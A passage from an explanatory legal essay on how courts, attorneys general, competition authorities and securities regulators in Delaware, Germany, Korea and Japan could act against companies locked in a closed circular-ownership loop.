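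Section 226 lets the court appoint a *custodian*, an outsider who takes over a company and normally keeps its business going. Only a shareholder can apply. B still qualifies, because a barred share remains its property, but B's board does not want A's board replaced. The court can act only if shareholders are too divided to elect directors, a divided board is harming the business, or the company has abandoned its business. These grounds also fit badly, since shareholders who cannot vote are not divided in any ordinary sense. Creditors can ask for a receiver, but only if the company is insolvent.

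Barring only one of the two blocks, as the literal wording of section 160(c) implies, would not change much. If A's block is barred, B elects A's board, but B has no eligible voter, so its directors stay on in the same way.

German law would require both companies to sell most of their shares long before this point. If they did not, their supervisory boards would eventually empty, because members' terms end even if no one has replaced them. A court would then appoint new members, and the management board must ask the court to do so if too few members remain to make decisions.

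### Action by the state

Delaware's attorney general can act without waiting for a shareholder. Section 284 of the Delaware Code lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then appoint receivers to wind the company up. Anything left after the company's debts are paid ordinarily goes to its shareholders. Dissolving A alone would therefore give its surplus to B, so the attorney general would have to proceed against every company in the loop.

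Officials have used such powers rarely and for other kinds of misconduct. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes dissolution by a court as an extreme remedy in every state. Its nearest example to an ownership loop is from 1890, when Nebraska's courts dissolved a company that served as a trust over competing distilleries. In 1958, Delaware's attorney general sued to revoke the charter of the Fifth Ward Republican Club, according to an opinion by Chancellor Seitz.

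Delaware gave its attorney general a similar power over LLCs in July 2018. The first case concerned four LLCs linked to Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking. The companies agreed to lose their certificates in June 2019, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019). By then Backpage had pleaded guilty and stopped operating, so the case is weak evidence of what the power could do to a solvent business that contested the case.

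A closed loop would also be harder to challenge legally, because Section 160(c) stops B from voting A's shares but does not forbid B to own them, and no crime is involved. The attorney general would have to argue that running a company with no possible voters is itself an abuse of the corporate form. A judge might accept this if the companies had also harmed customers or creditors, but probably not otherwise.

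Officials in other countries have comparable powers. In Korea, a prosecutor can ask a court to dissolve a company on certain grounds, and in Japan the justice minister can. A German state government can seek to dissolve an AG if its managers' unlawful conduct endangers the public and neither the supervisory board nor the shareholders remove them. In a fully closed loop, the shareholders could not remove the managers, so the last condition would be easier to meet than in an ordinary company. The government would still have to prove unlawful conduct.

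Competition authorities can act more precisely because they can break one link without dissolving anything. Korea's Fair Trade Commission can order a company to sell shares it holds in breach of the ban on reciprocal holdings, and the shares lose their votes once the company receives the order. The commission is still reviewing Korea Zinc's loop. American authorities have no general ban on loops to enforce, but they do police shared directors. In October 2022, the Justice Department announced that seven directors had resigned from the boards of five companies after it raised concerns under section 8 of the Clayton Act.

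Securities regulators mostly enforce disclosure. In September 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined 23 companies and individuals a total of more than $3.8 million for late reports on their shareholdings and trades. It can also enforce the ban on circular ownership involving mutual funds and other registered investment companies. These powers are of little use against a loop of private companies that has never sold shares to the public. The attorney general could still act against such a loop, but would first have to learn that it existed. A loop of Delaware companies no longer has to report its owners to the federal register of company owners.
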